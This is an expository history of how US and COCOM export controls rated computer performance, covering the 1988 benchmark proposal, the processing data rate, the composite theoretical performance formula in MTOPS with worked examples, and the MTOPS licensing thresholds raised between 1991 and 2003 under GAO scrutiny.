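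The simple vector processor described earlier needs 67 clock ticks to add 64 pairs of numbers. Its maximum speed is one addition per tick and its half-speed length is 3, so the formula gives 64/67 of an addition per tick. Real machines often had longer delays. A processor with a maximum speed of 100 megaflops and a half-speed length of 50 would reach only about 48 megaflops on vectors of 46 elements.

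Each of the four tests would have its own limit. Bailey and colleagues objected to a single weighted score because the right weights depend on the buyer's programs, which export officials usually do not know. A codebreaker might care mostly about LOGICB, and an aircraft designer might care about VECOPS. The committee did not suggest values for the four limits.

### Assuming that the buyer chooses well

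The committee treated export control as a game against an opponent and borrowed the idea of minimax from game theory, in which a player chooses the move that minimizes the opponent's largest possible gain. An official who cannot see the buyer's programs should therefore assume that they suit the machine perfectly. The committee reasoned that foreign buyers choose computers that fit their purposes.

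This led to an unusual rule for computers with several processors. For VECOPS, the Livermore kernels and LOGICB, the tester would measure one processor and multiply the result by the number of processors. If one processor reached 5 megaflops on VECOPS, a computer with sixteen would score 80 megaflops, whether or not the processors shared memory. The tester would deduct nothing for the time processors spend waiting for memory or for messages from each other.

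The committee admitted that this picture was never true of everyday work but argued that some programs come close. When each processor has its own memory, sixteen copies of a program can run as fast as one. The rule would have corrected the reversal in Lawrence's example, because the sixteen-processor hypercube would have scored eight times as much as the pair.

The same rule also removed the 25 percent deduction for shared memory. Bailey and colleagues noted that this deduction could be seen as a bias against computers with separate memories, which got no discount even though some programs were very hard to write for them. Whether separate memories were a disadvantage depended on which limit applied. If the rules capped the cumulative PDR, the hypercube was at a disadvantage, because it counted as 1,408 million bits per second, while sixteen processors with shared memory would have counted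 as 1,078 million. If the rules capped only the total PDR, its separate memories were an advantage, because it counted as 88 million.

Two members were uncomfortable with multiplying by the number of processors. They accepted that a worst case can be a realistic guide for many programs, but thought it may be too rare and too far from the average in some areas. They proposed instead running a copy of the test on every processor at the same time. Suppose four processors with shared memory each reach 10 megaflops alone but only 7.5 when all are busy. Multiplication gives 40 megaflops, and the simultaneous test gives 30. For processors with separate memories, the two methods should give about the same result because the copies do not slow each other down.

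The majority thought computers came close enough to perfect parallelism, often enough, for export controls to rely on that assumption. Toward Peak Performance would provide a check, since it measured the whole system at work on one problem. If a computer scored 80 megaflops by multiplication and 20 on the equations, officials would at least know that its processors did not always work together efficiently. The committee agreed unanimously on its recommendations for single processors but left the scoring of multiprocessors open for further discussion.

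The 1988 benchmark proposal excluded array processors on the grounds that they needed special study. It therefore offered no way to measure one of the designs that processing data rate (PDR) handled worst.

### Measured speed against calculated speed

A benchmark avoids most arguments about definitions. Nobody has to decide whether a register is storage or how many bits a base register adds, because the measured time reflects the whole design. The four tests also covered 64-bit arithmetic and logical operations. For multiprocessors, though, three of the four scores would have been partly theoretical, because a tester would measure one processor and calculate the rest.

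Benchmarks can also be used to compare a computer with the rest of the market. The 1988 study *Global Trends in Computer Technology and Their Impact on Export Control* proposed strict controls on a certain percentage of the most powerful computers, as ranked by generally accepted benchmarks. The threshold would rise as computers became faster. The National Academies subpanel on computer technology supported this proposal in 1991. Gordon Bell, in *If you like pointless exercises*, also argued that year for thresholds based on benchmarks that the industry already knew.

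A more serious difficulty is that the seller benefits from a low score. The freedom to rewrite the program for Toward Peak Performance is useful only if the manufacturer makes an honest effort. As a partial defence, the committee proposed averaging only the best three of the five Livermore results and the better half of the vector results, so a few poor scores would not help the exporter. It also wanted independent laboratories to run the tests and publish the results widely, so a manufacturer that arranged a poor score would make its computer look slow to all its customers. This would deter most large firms, though probably not one with a special model for export.

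Software can change a benchmark result even when everyone is honest. In May 2000 a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department considered thresholds based on Linpack, the family of tests that includes Toward Peak Performance. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, the advisers warned that a different operating system would change the result. An exporter might not know which one the customer would use. A new compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can also make a computer faster after delivery. A theoretical rating stays the same in both cases.

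Industry representatives told GAO that manufacturers would never agree on which benchmarks to use, and that designers could get around any benchmark once the government had chosen it, an objection that also applies to formulas. Other experts proposed requiring licences for computers fast enough to enter the list of the world's 500 most powerful systems, or a higher part of it. They pointed out that the list used a public benchmark that anyone could test, and that one or two new chips would not suddenly change the threshold.

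Testing also costs money and takes time. Manufacturers sell the same model with different amounts of memory and numbers of processors, and each version may perform differently. The multiplication rule would have kept the number of tests down, but Toward Peak Performance still required testing a complete system. For the largest machines, that could mean taking a computer worth millions of dollars out of use or testing it just before shipment. Bailey and colleagues did not estimate the cost.

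Benchmarks are also hard to use for a manufacturer that wants to adjust a design to avoid a licence requirement. Engineers can estimate the results by simulation, but an official score requires a working machine. Access is also a problem for export officials when they want to know whether a foreign supplier already offers a computer as fast, because a published specification is easier to get than time on the machine.

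Finally, someone would have had to run the tests. The committee offered the Bureau of Standards' help in setting up testing services in the United States. But a COCOM threshold also had to work in Japan and western Europe, where governments would have needed their own laboratories or had to trust the American ones.

### A return to formulas

Within months, in December 1988, the Commerce Department published a proposed definition of a supercomputer, as a trade law passed that year required. The proposal set the threshold at 160 megaflops, the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1, and included a standard formula for calculating a computer's performance. Until then, according to Goodman and colleagues, the government had worked informally with the few manufacturers concerned. Under an arrangement dating from 1984, the United States and Japan controlled about ten of the fastest computers by name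 and added new machines that exceeded 100 megaflops.

A revised proposal in January 1990 had three thresholds, at 100, 150 and 300 megaflops, with security requirements that depended mainly on the country of destination. It still did not use the four benchmarks.

It is unclear why Commerce passed them over. The committee's report may have seemed too incomplete, since it set no limits, gave no method for array processors and reached no full agreement on multiprocessors. Officials may also have doubted that the other COCOM members would accept a system of laboratory tests, or they may have needed a definition quickly to comply with the new law. There is no firm evidence for any of these explanations.

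In June 1990, COCOM settled its members' choice of metric by adopting composite theoretical performance as part of a wider reform of its controls. Exporters could calculate it, like PDR, without running a program.

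## Composite theoretical performance: why it was adopted and how it is calculated

Composite theoretical performance (CTP) is a weighted sum of the peak rates of all the parts of a computer that can calculate at the same time. Parts that work on short numbers get less weight, and every part except the fastest usually gets a further reduction. The unit is MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. For a processor with a single floating-point unit, 1 MTOPS equals a million 64-bit floating-point operations per second, but other kinds of operation count at different rates.

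### The change of metric in 1990 and 1991

COCOM began its reform in January 1990. In June, it adopted CTP and cut its industrial list by a third. On 23 May 1991, in Paris, the United States and sixteen allies agreed to halve the remaining controls and keep only a "Core List" of militarily important goods. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Multilateral Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) announced the agreement for the White House the next day. The agreement ended controls on most of the computers that American firms were then exporting, and COCOM planned to have the new lists fully in force by 1 September 1991.

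Separate talks covered supercomputers. On 16 November 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to sign an export bill and ordered government departments to pursue its main aims without it. Two of the orders in the George H. W. Bush Presidential Library's *Memorandum of Disapproval* (1990) concerned supercomputers, and neither called for a new metric. One required the Secretary of State to open negotiations on multilateral controls by 1 January 1991, so that other suppliers could not undermine the American controls. The other required the government, by 1 June, to consult industry and publish a method of adjusting licence conditions as computers became faster.

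COCOM had adopted CTP five months before Bush's memorandum, so the formula cannot have originated with the memorandum. The negotiations may still have given the Commerce Department an opportunity to apply CTP to supercomputers, which the government had until then identified by their speed in megaflops. Gordon Bell, then chief scientist at the computer maker Stardent, thought Commerce had treated the request for negotiations as a mandate to redefine the supercomputer.

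The talks with Japan ended on 6 June 1991. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (1991) gave the 195 MTOPS definition the next day. The two governments also hoped to involve European countries whose firms were starting to build supercomputers. A formula probably suited that aim better than the older practice of controlling American and Japanese machines by name.

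The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) dates the use of CTP in ordinary US licensing from August 1991. Elsewhere the guide describes the formula as "implemented in 1990", which probably refers to COCOM's decision. The August date fits the other evidence, since Bell still called PDR the current metric in May 1991 and Commerce published a guide to calculating CTP that November.

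### Recorded reasons and probable reasons

The 2006 guide is also the best official account of what CTP was for. The committee of industry and government representatives that drafted it wrote that a rating for export control must be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single number for each computer. The same four requirements had appeared in the 1991 guide.

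The 1988 benchmark proposal failed at least two of these requirements, because its results depended on software and it gave each computer four scores. This makes Commerce's return to a formula easier to understand, although the requirements appeared in print only after the decision.

According to the guide, CTP's designers expected processors to become much faster and more complex. In the years that followed, clock speeds rose nearly a hundredfold and the number of logic gates on a chip rose at least a thousandfold. The committee wrote this with fifteen years of hindsight, while explaining why it had replaced CTP.

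None of this explains why PDR had to be replaced, since PDR was also a single number that required no test program. The White House said the lists were overhauled in 1991 because the strategic situation had changed and because some technologies had spread so fast that the old lists were becoming obsolete. Both reasons concern which goods to control, and a government could have acted on them by raising the PDR limits.

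The most likely reason for the change is that PDR no longer worked on many designs, as Lawrence's review had found in 1989. CTP corrects several of the faults identified in that review. It drops instruction lengths and address bits, covers logic processors, and combines processors with separate memories. Officials very probably had these problems in mind, but no official statement from 1990 or 1991 confirms it.

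### Step 1: the effective calculating rate

The Technical Note in the Bureau of Export Administration's February 1994 rule divides the calculation into three steps. This note replaced an earlier one, so some details may have been different in 1991. The basic structure was probably the same, because Bell's 1991 list of components already included rates for logical, integer and floating-point operations, word length, several constants, and data rates for input and output.

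An exporter first identifies the machine's computing elements, the units that perform arithmetic or logic. These are typically arithmetic logic units, and one chip may contain several. Elements that only run disks, displays or communications do not count. For each remaining element, the exporter finds an effective calculating rate, R, from the time the element takes to perform an operation. If that time is in microseconds, R is in millions of operations per second.

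| What the computing element can do | Effective calculating rate, R |
|---|---|
| Floating-point arithmetic | 1 ÷ addition time or 1 ÷ multiplication time, whichever is larger |
| Fixed-point arithmetic | 1 ÷ (3 × addition time) |
| Fixed-point multiplication but not addition | 1 ÷ multiplication time |
| Both floating-point and fixed-point arithmetic | Calculate both rates |
| Simple logic but no arithmetic | 1 ÷ (3 × time for an exclusive OR) |
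| Specialised logic only | Results per microsecond × word length ÷ 64 |

An exclusive OR compares two rows of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Specialised logic processors use neither this operation nor ordinary arithmetic.

The factor of 3 means that a fixed-point addition counts as a third of a floating-point operation with the same word length. The note includes no explanation for the factor, though a fixed-point addition is a simpler operation. PDR had given fixed-point additions far more weight.

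The CTP rules also specify how to time a vector processor, which the PDR definitions had left unclear. The exporter uses the interval between results if that gives a faster rate than the full time of one operation. For example, suppose a processor runs at 100 million clock cycles per second and takes four cycles to complete each addition, but produces a new result every cycle. It is rated at 100 million additions per second instead of 25 million.

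The exporter times operations between registers if the element has any, and otherwise times operations that involve memory. Lawrence's question about whether registers count as storage therefore no longer arises. The exporter uses the shortest time that the manufacturer certifies, but ignores unusually fast special cases such as multiplying by 0 or 1.

Some elements perform several operations in one clock tick. If the operations are identical, such as two additions, the exporter divides the length of the tick by the number of operations to get the time for each. If they are different, such as an addition and a multiplication, the exporter treats the element as two elements. This affects the rating because only the fastest element counts in full. At 100 million ticks per second, a 64-bit processor that does two floating-point additions per tick has a CTP of 200 MTOPS. One that does an addition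 and a multiplication per tick has a CTP of 100 + 0.75 × 100 = 175 MTOPS. Both have a peak rate of 200 megaflops, but the processor with the lower rating is probably more useful, because most scientific programs need both operations.

### Step 2: the word-length adjustment

The exporter next multiplies R by an adjustment for word length, L, to get the theoretical performance (TP) of the element:

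**TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + word length ÷ 96**

The word length here is the number of bits in an operand. If the operands of one operation have different lengths, the exporter uses the longest. The constants make L equal to 1 for 64 bits:

| Word length, bits | Adjustment, L |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 1.67 |

Halving the word length from 64 to 32 bits therefore reduces the rating by only a third if the processor runs at the same speed. A processor that performs 100 million operations per second at 64 bits and 200 million at 32 bits is rated at 100 MTOPS for 64-bit numbers and 133 MTOPS for 32-bit numbers.

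The exporter calculates TP for every word length the element supports and keeps the largest result, so adding a feature can no longer lower a rating. Lawrence had suggested the same approach, but it is unclear whether the designers of CTP got the idea from that review. The adjustment does not apply to specialised logic processors because their R already depends on word length.

The minicomputer from the PDR example shows how the first two steps work together. It takes 0.4 microseconds to add two 16-bit fixed-point numbers and 1.6 microseconds to add two 32-bit floating-point numbers. If it has no other word lengths, and one element does both kinds of arithmetic, the calculation is:

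| | Fixed-point | Floating-point |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1 ÷ (3 × 0.4) = 0.83 | 1 ÷ 1.6 = 0.63 |
| L | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| TP, MTOPS | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The two results happen to be equal, so the minicomputer has a CTP of 0.42 MTOPS. Doubling the speed of either kind of addition doubles the rating to 0.83, whereas under PDR, speeding up fixed-point addition raised the rating more.

The minicomputer, rated at 0.42 MTOPS, had exceeded the "red line" for mainframe sales to the Soviet bloc in 1985, but its rating was very low by the standards of the new rules. HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) gives 12.5 MTOPS as the basic US control level before September 1993, about thirty times higher.

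### Step 3: combining the elements

If a computer has only one computing element, its CTP equals its TP. Otherwise the exporter ranks the elements from fastest to slowest and adds them up:

**CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ**

The fastest element counts in full. Each of the others has a coefficient, C, which depends on how the elements are connected.

When elements share memory, the coefficient is 0.75 for every element after the first, according to a later edition of the same note in the Commerce Control List's *Category 4*. PDR had used the same figure for additional processors with a common memory. Elements share memory if they use any common section of solid-state memory, including a cache, but a shared disk does not count.

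Exporters may use a lower coefficient for machines whose elements must take turns using a single channel to main memory, provided that no element exceeds 30 MTOPS and the ordinary calculation gives no more than 194 MTOPS. The lower coefficient is 0.75 divided by the number of elements that share the channel. For example, four elements of 20 MTOPS come to 20 + 3 × 0.75 × 20 = 65 MTOPS by the ordinary rule, and 20 + 3 × 0.1875 × 20 ≈ 31 MTOPS by this one. The 194 MTOPS limit was just below the original supercomputer threshold of 195, so in 1991 an exporter could not have used the lower coefficient to bring a supercomputer under that threshold.

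When elements have separate memory, the coefficient depends on the speed of the links and on an element's position in the ranking. The exporter adds up the maximum data rates, in megabytes per second, of all the channels connected to an element and divides the total by 20. The result, capped at 1, is the link factor, k.

| Position of the element | Coefficient, C |
|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 × k |
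| 33 to 64 | 0.60 × k |
| 65 to 256 | 0.45 × k |
| 257 and above | 0.30 × k |

The falling coefficients match the experience that it is usually harder to keep a very large number of processors busy. The link factor has one exception. If an element, or a group of elements sharing memory, exceeds 50 MTOPS, the coefficient for positions 2 to 12 is 0.75 regardless of link speed.

The exporter does not combine the ratings of elements connected only by a local area network, a wide area network, shared input/output equipment or software. Elements with separate memories are combined only if specially designed hardware connects them.

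Many machines have both shared and separate memory, such as those with several cabinets that each contain four processors sharing a common memory. The exporter first combines the performance figures for the processors in each cabinet, then combines the results for the cabinets using the rules for separate memory.

The sum includes only elements that can work at the same time. To identify them, the exporter works out a sequence of instructions that starts the slowest element first and the fastest last, and checks which elements are busy at each clock cycle. The exporter then uses the combination with the highest CTP. If the manufacturer claims in a manual or sales brochure that the computer works in parallel, the exporter must assume that it does, which can raise the computer's rating.

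### Three worked examples

A hypothetical 64-bit vector processor runs at 100 million ticks per second. It has a floating-point adder, a floating-point multiplier and a fixed-point adder, each of which can accept new numbers on every tick. A long vector instruction keeps one unit busy for many ticks, so the processor has time to start the other two.

The floating-point units each have an R of 100, and the fixed-point adder has an R of 100 ÷ 3 = 33.3. The word-length adjustment is 1, so these are also their TPs. All three use the same memory:

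CTP = 100 + 0.75 × 100 + 0.75 × 33.3 = 200 MTOPS

This is just above the supercomputer level of 1991. The figure happens to match the processor's peak rate of 200 megaflops, because the fixed-point adder adds exactly as much as the discount removes from the multiplier.

**Four vector processors with shared memory.** Together the four processors have eight floating-point elements and four fixed-point elements. They all share memory, so the exporter combines all twelve in one sum:

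CTP = 100 + 0.75 × 7 × 100 + 0.75 × 4 × 33.3 = 725 MTOPS

This is slightly more than 3.6 times the rating of one processor. Under PDR, four equal processors with shared memory were rated at 3.25 times one processor. The ratios differ because PDR discounted whole processors, while CTP discounts the elements inside them, so even a single processor's rating is already discounted.

In one example of a cluster with slow links, 100 microprocessors each have their own memory and a single computing element that performs 20 million 64-bit floating-point operations per second. Specially designed links connect them, and the channels at each processor have a combined data rate of 5 megabytes per second. The link factor is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25.

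| Processors | Number | Coefficient with link factor | Contribution, MTOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 to 32 | 31 | 0.1875 | 116 |
| 33 to 64 | 32 | 0.15 | 96 |
| 65 to 100 | 36 | 0.1125 | 81 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **313** |

The cluster's peak rate is 2,000 megaflops, two and a half times that of the four vector processors, but its CTP is less than half of theirs. With links of 20 megabytes per second, its CTP would be 1,193 MTOPS, and faster links would not raise it further. If an ordinary office network connected the same 100 microprocessors, the CTP would be 20 MTOPS, the same as that of a single microprocessor.

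Whether 313 is a fair rating depends on the buyer's program. A weather simulation whose processors exchange data constantly might well run faster on the four vector processors, but the cluster would be much faster for a hundred separate calculations that need no communication. For machines with slow links, CTP is far less cautious than the 1988 multiplication rule because it assumes that a buyer can achieve much less. The 1988 rule would have counted all 100 processors in full.

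The exception for powerful elements changes the result completely for a small cluster. Suppose the four vector processors have separate memories and the same slow links. Each is a group of three elements with a combined 200 MTOPS, and together they fill positions 1 to 12. The link factor therefore does not apply:

CTP = 200 + 0.75 × 3 × 200 = 650 MTOPS

A fifth processor starts at position 13, where the link factor does apply. It adds only 0.75 × 0.25 × 200 = 37.5 MTOPS, compared with 150 for each of the three before it. The exception prevents a manufacturer from greatly reducing the rating of a small, powerful system by fitting slow links.

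### What the rules for separate memory corrected

CTP corrects the reversal in Lawrence's comparison, where PDR rated a hypercube of sixteen processors below two of the same processors with a shared memory. If each processor is one computing element, the pair still has 1.75 times the rating of one processor. The hypercube has 1 + 15 × 0.75 = 12.25 times that rating if each processor's links total at least 20 megabytes per second, and 3.8 times if they total 5 megabytes per second. The hypercube rates below the pair only if the links at each processor total less than about 1.3 megabytes per second and the processors are too slow for the exception. A hypercube with links that slow might be worse than the pair for programs that exchange a lot of data.

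The coefficients also removed the need for a second total like PDR's cumulative rate. CTP includes the connected processors in the computer's main rating, so every control threshold applies to them.

CTP also made array processors easier to rate, though the task was still not straightforward. In the earlier example of an array with 1,000 elements, the possible PDRs differed by a factor of a thousand. If each element has a TP of 1 MTOPS, a separate memory and fast links, the array's CTP is 353 MTOPS. An official who treated the array as one element performing 1,000 identical operations per tick might get 1,000 MTOPS. The gap between the two results is still large, but it is less than a factor of three.

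The metric's weak point was its distinction between special hardware and an ordinary network. The rating of the cluster in the third example falls from 313 to 20 MTOPS when the buyer connects the processors with standard office equipment. The change might slow some programs badly but would hardly affect others. A buyer could also connect the processors after delivery.

### Gordon Bell's objections

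Bell attacked the proposed CTP formula in May 1991, before the US began using it in licensing. Bell thought CTP had no physical meaning and called its unit millions of "thing" operations per second. PDR was acceptable as a single number, because engineers could check it by experiment and it nearly matched the peak speed that manufacturers advertised.

A computer can exceed its rated CTP, at least under the 1994 formula. The four vector processors with shared memory have a CTP of 725 MTOPS and a peak rate of 800 megaflops, so a program that reached 91 percent of the peak rate would perform more floating-point operations per second than the CTP figure. The cluster with slow links needs to reach only 16 percent of its peak rate to exceed its CTP, which is easy if the processors work independently. Bell's complaint that no machine could ever deliver its rated CTP was therefore too strong, and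 the Bureau of Industry and Security was not quite right to describe CTP in 2006 as a "not to exceed" value.

Bell's argument about what the number meant was stronger. The CTP formula combines different operations using chosen coefficients, so a CTP of 725 MTOPS is not the speed of any particular program. An engineer can time an addition, but no experiment on the machine can confirm that a fixed-point addition should count a third as much as a floating-point one. However, PDR also contained unexplained weights, and it did not reliably measure 64-bit arithmetic, as Bell suggested it did, because exporters had to use the shortest operands available. Bell may have been thinking of supercomputers, many of which had no floating-point numbers shorter than 64 bits.

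Another objection was that a machine with fast logical operations on 16-bit data could get the same rating as one that does 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. The formula shows how fast it would have to be. Each operation in the table gives a single element a rating of 100 MTOPS:

| Operation | Millions per second needed for 100 MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 64-bit floating-point addition or multiplication | 100 |
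| 32-bit floating-point addition or multiplication | 150 |
| 64-bit fixed-point addition | 300 |
| 16-bit fixed-point addition | 600 |
| 16-bit exclusive OR, in a processor without arithmetic | 600 |
| 16-bit specialised logic operation | 400 |
| 64-bit specialised logic operation | 100 |

Bell was right that the ratings could be equal, but under the 1994 rules the 16-bit logic processor would need to work four to six times as fast. A designer could easily achieve this by putting six exclusive-OR circuits on a chip and running them together, since each is tiny compared with a floating-point multiplier. The formula would count these as six identical operations per tick and give the chip the same rating as a far more complex one.

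Processing data rate (PDR) ignored logical operations. Composite theoretical performance (CTP) measured them on the same scale as other operations, so very different machines could receive equal ratings. A high rating for a machine that is fast only at logic might still be deserved if the machine is used for codebreaking. The formula counts logic speed only in processors that lack arithmetic, or in logic units that can run at the same time as the arithmetic units. An ordinary computer with a single computing element therefore gets no higher rating if that element becomes faster only at logic.

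Bell would have preferred one or two benchmarks that the industry already used, such as Linpack, the Livermore kernels or the SPEC tests. The choice would depend on whether the government wanted to control weapons calculations, real-time control or decryption. These benchmarks could have measured performance in each use more accurately. But one computer can serve all three purposes, so officials might have needed several scores and limits for it, which would have conflicted with the requirement for a single rating.

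A theoretical rating also works for parallel and unusual designs, including those that cannot run a standard program. The 2006 guide credits CTP with covering a broad range of products and architectures. By May 1994, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations* (1994), the rules used it for individual microprocessors, from 80 MTOPS, and for circuit boards that could be combined into a system above 260 MTOPS. A manufacturer can calculate a chip's CTP from its design, even though the chip alone cannot run a test such as solving a set of linear equations.

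Bell also worried about how many companies the new metric would affect. Commerce was interested in computers between about 200 and 1,500 MTOPS, close to the range of powerful workstations and microprocessors. Their manufacturers would have to spend time on CTP calculations instead of building computers. Customers could match a supercomputer's total speed by buying enough boxes of 50 to 100 megaflops each, all below the control line. The rule for ordinary networks did not prevent this, because any number of such boxes on an office network had the same rating as the fastest one.

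Bell suggested that manufacturers should propose a metric that changed over time, once the government had explained what it wanted to control. Bush's order of November 1990 had a similar aim for licence conditions. But the constants in the CTP formula stayed the same as processors became faster. A link still counted as fast at 20 megabytes per second, and an element as powerful at 50 MTOPS. Both figures appear in the 1994 note and in the later edition in *Category 4*, by which time the basic control threshold for a complete computer had reached 6,500 MTOPS.

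## Rising thresholds and the change to adjusted peak performance in 2006

A fixed speed threshold covers more ordinary machines every year as computers get faster. In 1991 the National Academies subpanel on computer technology warned that this was about to happen to the 100-megaflop threshold for supercomputers, which experts expected desktop computers to pass by the end of the year. The government would then have had to monitor tens of thousands of sites instead of a few hundred, which the subpanel thought no agency could do. Prices were also falling. A Sun workstation cost about $10,000 per million instructions per second in 1985 and less than $750 in 1990.

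Composite theoretical performance (CTP) replaced the megaflops figure that summer, but the new thresholds were fixed numbers too.

### A threshold that moves with the market

The 1988 *Global Trends* study described a relative threshold, which the subpanel supported. The limit would be the speed of the slowest machine among the most powerful n percent. For example, if the market consists of 50,000 scientific computers and the government controls the top 1 percent, the threshold is the speed of the 500th fastest. If that speed later rises from 10,000 to 17,000 megaflops, the threshold rises by 70 percent without a new decision.

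The size of the top 1 percent depends on which computers officials count. It is 500 machines out of 50,000, but if officials also count 10 million personal computers, it grows to 100,500 and includes every scientific computer on the market. They could count models instead, but then a model with two buyers counts as much as one with a million. The subpanel did not choose a value for n or say which computers to count.

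A ranking also needs current data from around the world, and some owners of fast computers prefer not to disclose them. The best-known public ranking, the list of the world's 500 most powerful systems, began only in 1993. According to GAO's December 2000 report, the list's compilers relied partly on questionnaire replies.

GAO also described a simpler index from Sandia National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. Every six months the Secretary of Commerce would determine which American microprocessors had entered mass production, and the threshold would be a multiple of the speed of one such chip. For example, with a multiple of 8 and a chip rated at 3,000 MTOPS, the limit would be 24,000 MTOPS. Some experts doubted that the sales data would be reliable, and some in the industry doubted that the government could keep up with the market.

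One government official's more basic objection was that a market index has nothing to do with national security. It always restricts some computers, even if weapons designers no longer need machines that fast, and releases others even if designers still need them.

The subpanel also suggested a "sunset" provision, which needed no ranking. Controls on a product would lapse after a set time unless a government agency objected. The period might be ten years for a machine costing at least $1 million and two years for one costing $4,000 or less.

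### The MTOPS levels from 1991 to 2003

Successive presidents raised the fixed levels instead of adopting an index. In January 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) dropped the word "supercomputer" and sorted all countries into four computer tiers. Tier 1, mainly western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia, had no speed limit. Tier 2 included South Korea, South Africa, most of Latin America and part of central Europe. Tier 3 included China, India, Pakistan, the former Soviet Union and much of the Middle East. Tier 4 consisted of seven countries that the United States regarded as sponsors of terrorism.

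The table lists the level above which an export needed a licence. Most of the later figures come from GAO's reports and from *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter in a Commerce Department report on export controls.

| Date | Level, MTOPS | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Revised definition of a supercomputer |
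| January 1996 | 10,000 | Tier 2 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Tier 3, military and weapons-related buyers |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | Tier 2 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
| January 2000 | 6,500 | Tier 3, military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 and 12,500 | Tier 3, civilian and military buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3, civilian and military buyers |
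| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3; tier 2 joined tier 1 and lost its limit |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 |
| December 2003 | 190,000 | General level in the control list, previously 28,000 |

The figure of 190,000 appears twice because exporters had to check two rules. From 2002, they could ship computers rated up to that figure to civilian buyers in tier 3 under a licence exception, which is a standing, conditional permission. The United States made this change without the agreement of the other Wassenaar states. In December 2003, the general level rose to the same figure, so most sales below it no longer needed the exception.

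The regulations contained other MTOPS figures, and officials did not keep them all up to date. The level for tier 4 was still 6 MTOPS in 2006, about the speed of Intel's 386 microprocessor. A clause on notifying Congress had an exemption for computers of up to 500 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) deleted the exemption, admitting that earlier revisions had repeatedly overlooked it. The bureau added that by then no computer controlled for national security reasons was that slow.

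### How fast the levels rose

The threshold rose 974-fold, from 195 MTOPS in June 1991 to 190,000 in December 2003, an average of 73 percent a year or a doubling every 15 months. The two figures governed different things, so the tier 3 level for civilian buyers is a fairer measure. It rose from 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 to 190,000 in January 2002, also an average of 73 percent a year.

The increases were uneven. The civilian level for tier 3 rose by about 17 percent a year until July 1999 and then tripled every year until January 2002.

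Ordinary processors improved more slowly over the long run. Intel's 386, introduced in 1985, was rated at about 6 MTOPS. Its fastest Pentium III in October 1999 was rated at 1,710 MTOPS in GAO's report of that November, which amounts to growth of roughly 50 percent a year over fourteen years. The Pentium III's rating was nearly nine times the supercomputer level of 1991. Single chips from Motorola and AMD, at 2,469 and 2,130 MTOPS, already exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers in tier 3.

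The levels rose faster than the chips because officials began to allow for computers with more processors. Each of these increases had a particular computer behind it:

| Announced | Tier 3 level, MTOPS | Computer used to justify it | Rating per processor, MTOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 8 Intel Xeon processors, 12,251 MTOPS | 1,531 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 8 newer processors, 26,000 MTOPS | 3,250 |
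| January 2002 | 190,000 | 32 Intel Itanium processors, nearly 190,000 MTOPS | About 5,900 |

The level rose fifteenfold between the first and last rows because the rating per processor and the number of processors each rose about fourfold. Faster chips explain the higher rating, but the increase in the number of processors depended on a judgement that 32-processor computers had become ordinary products.

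### GAO's objections and the government's reply

A November 1997 law required the President to justify to Congress every increase in the tier 3 threshold. The justification had to cover the availability of the affected computers from other countries, their military uses, and the effect of those uses on American security. GAO reviewed the justifications and found each one incomplete.

GAO had already criticised the evidence for the 1996 levels in September 1998, when it reported that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market and that none of them had lost a sale in tier 3 to a foreign competitor. China had built computers of about 2,500 MTOPS, but in small numbers and of lower quality. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. The Commerce Department called this way of measuring availability a Cold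 War concept that made little sense in a global market.

The dispute in 1999 was over two terms that the President's July report did not define. The report relied on the idea that certain computers were "widely available" and therefore "uncontrollable". The Defense Department wrote that manufacturers would produce four- and eight-processor computers in the millions, but GAO cited an industry forecast of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines in 2000. Buyers also needed the manufacturer's help to add a Pentium III to an eight-processor machine. Commerce answered that the terms required judgement.

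GAO's strongest evidence concerned the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. The President's report of December 2001 predicted that computers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002 and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was making one. Others planned to wait until 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one, because they thought there was too little software and the market was too small. Commerce had taken the prediction from the industry without formally studying foreign supply.

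The executive branch made its fullest case for raising the thresholds in July 1999. It argued that the armed forces used computers of every speed for almost every kind of military work, so no threshold could separate harmless machines from dangerous ones. It said it was raising the levels only because it could no longer control the machines below them. Exporters could already ship processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a licence, and the other parts of a four- or eight-processor computer were mostly free of controls.

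This argument is convincing for computers that a buyer could assemble from shop-bought parts, but much weaker for a 32-processor machine that only one company sold. According to *High Performance Computers*, the government's rule was to set thresholds just above what buyers of concern could get from non-American sources. By that test, the 2002 increase came too early.

The State Department accepted some of GAO's criticisms in 2002 but replied that buyers could reach the same speeds by linking smaller computers into a cluster. The Defense Department had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster was not equivalent to a single fast machine. GAO added that the new level would let countries of concern buy computers they had struggled to build themselves.

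### Why a higher level could not repair the formula

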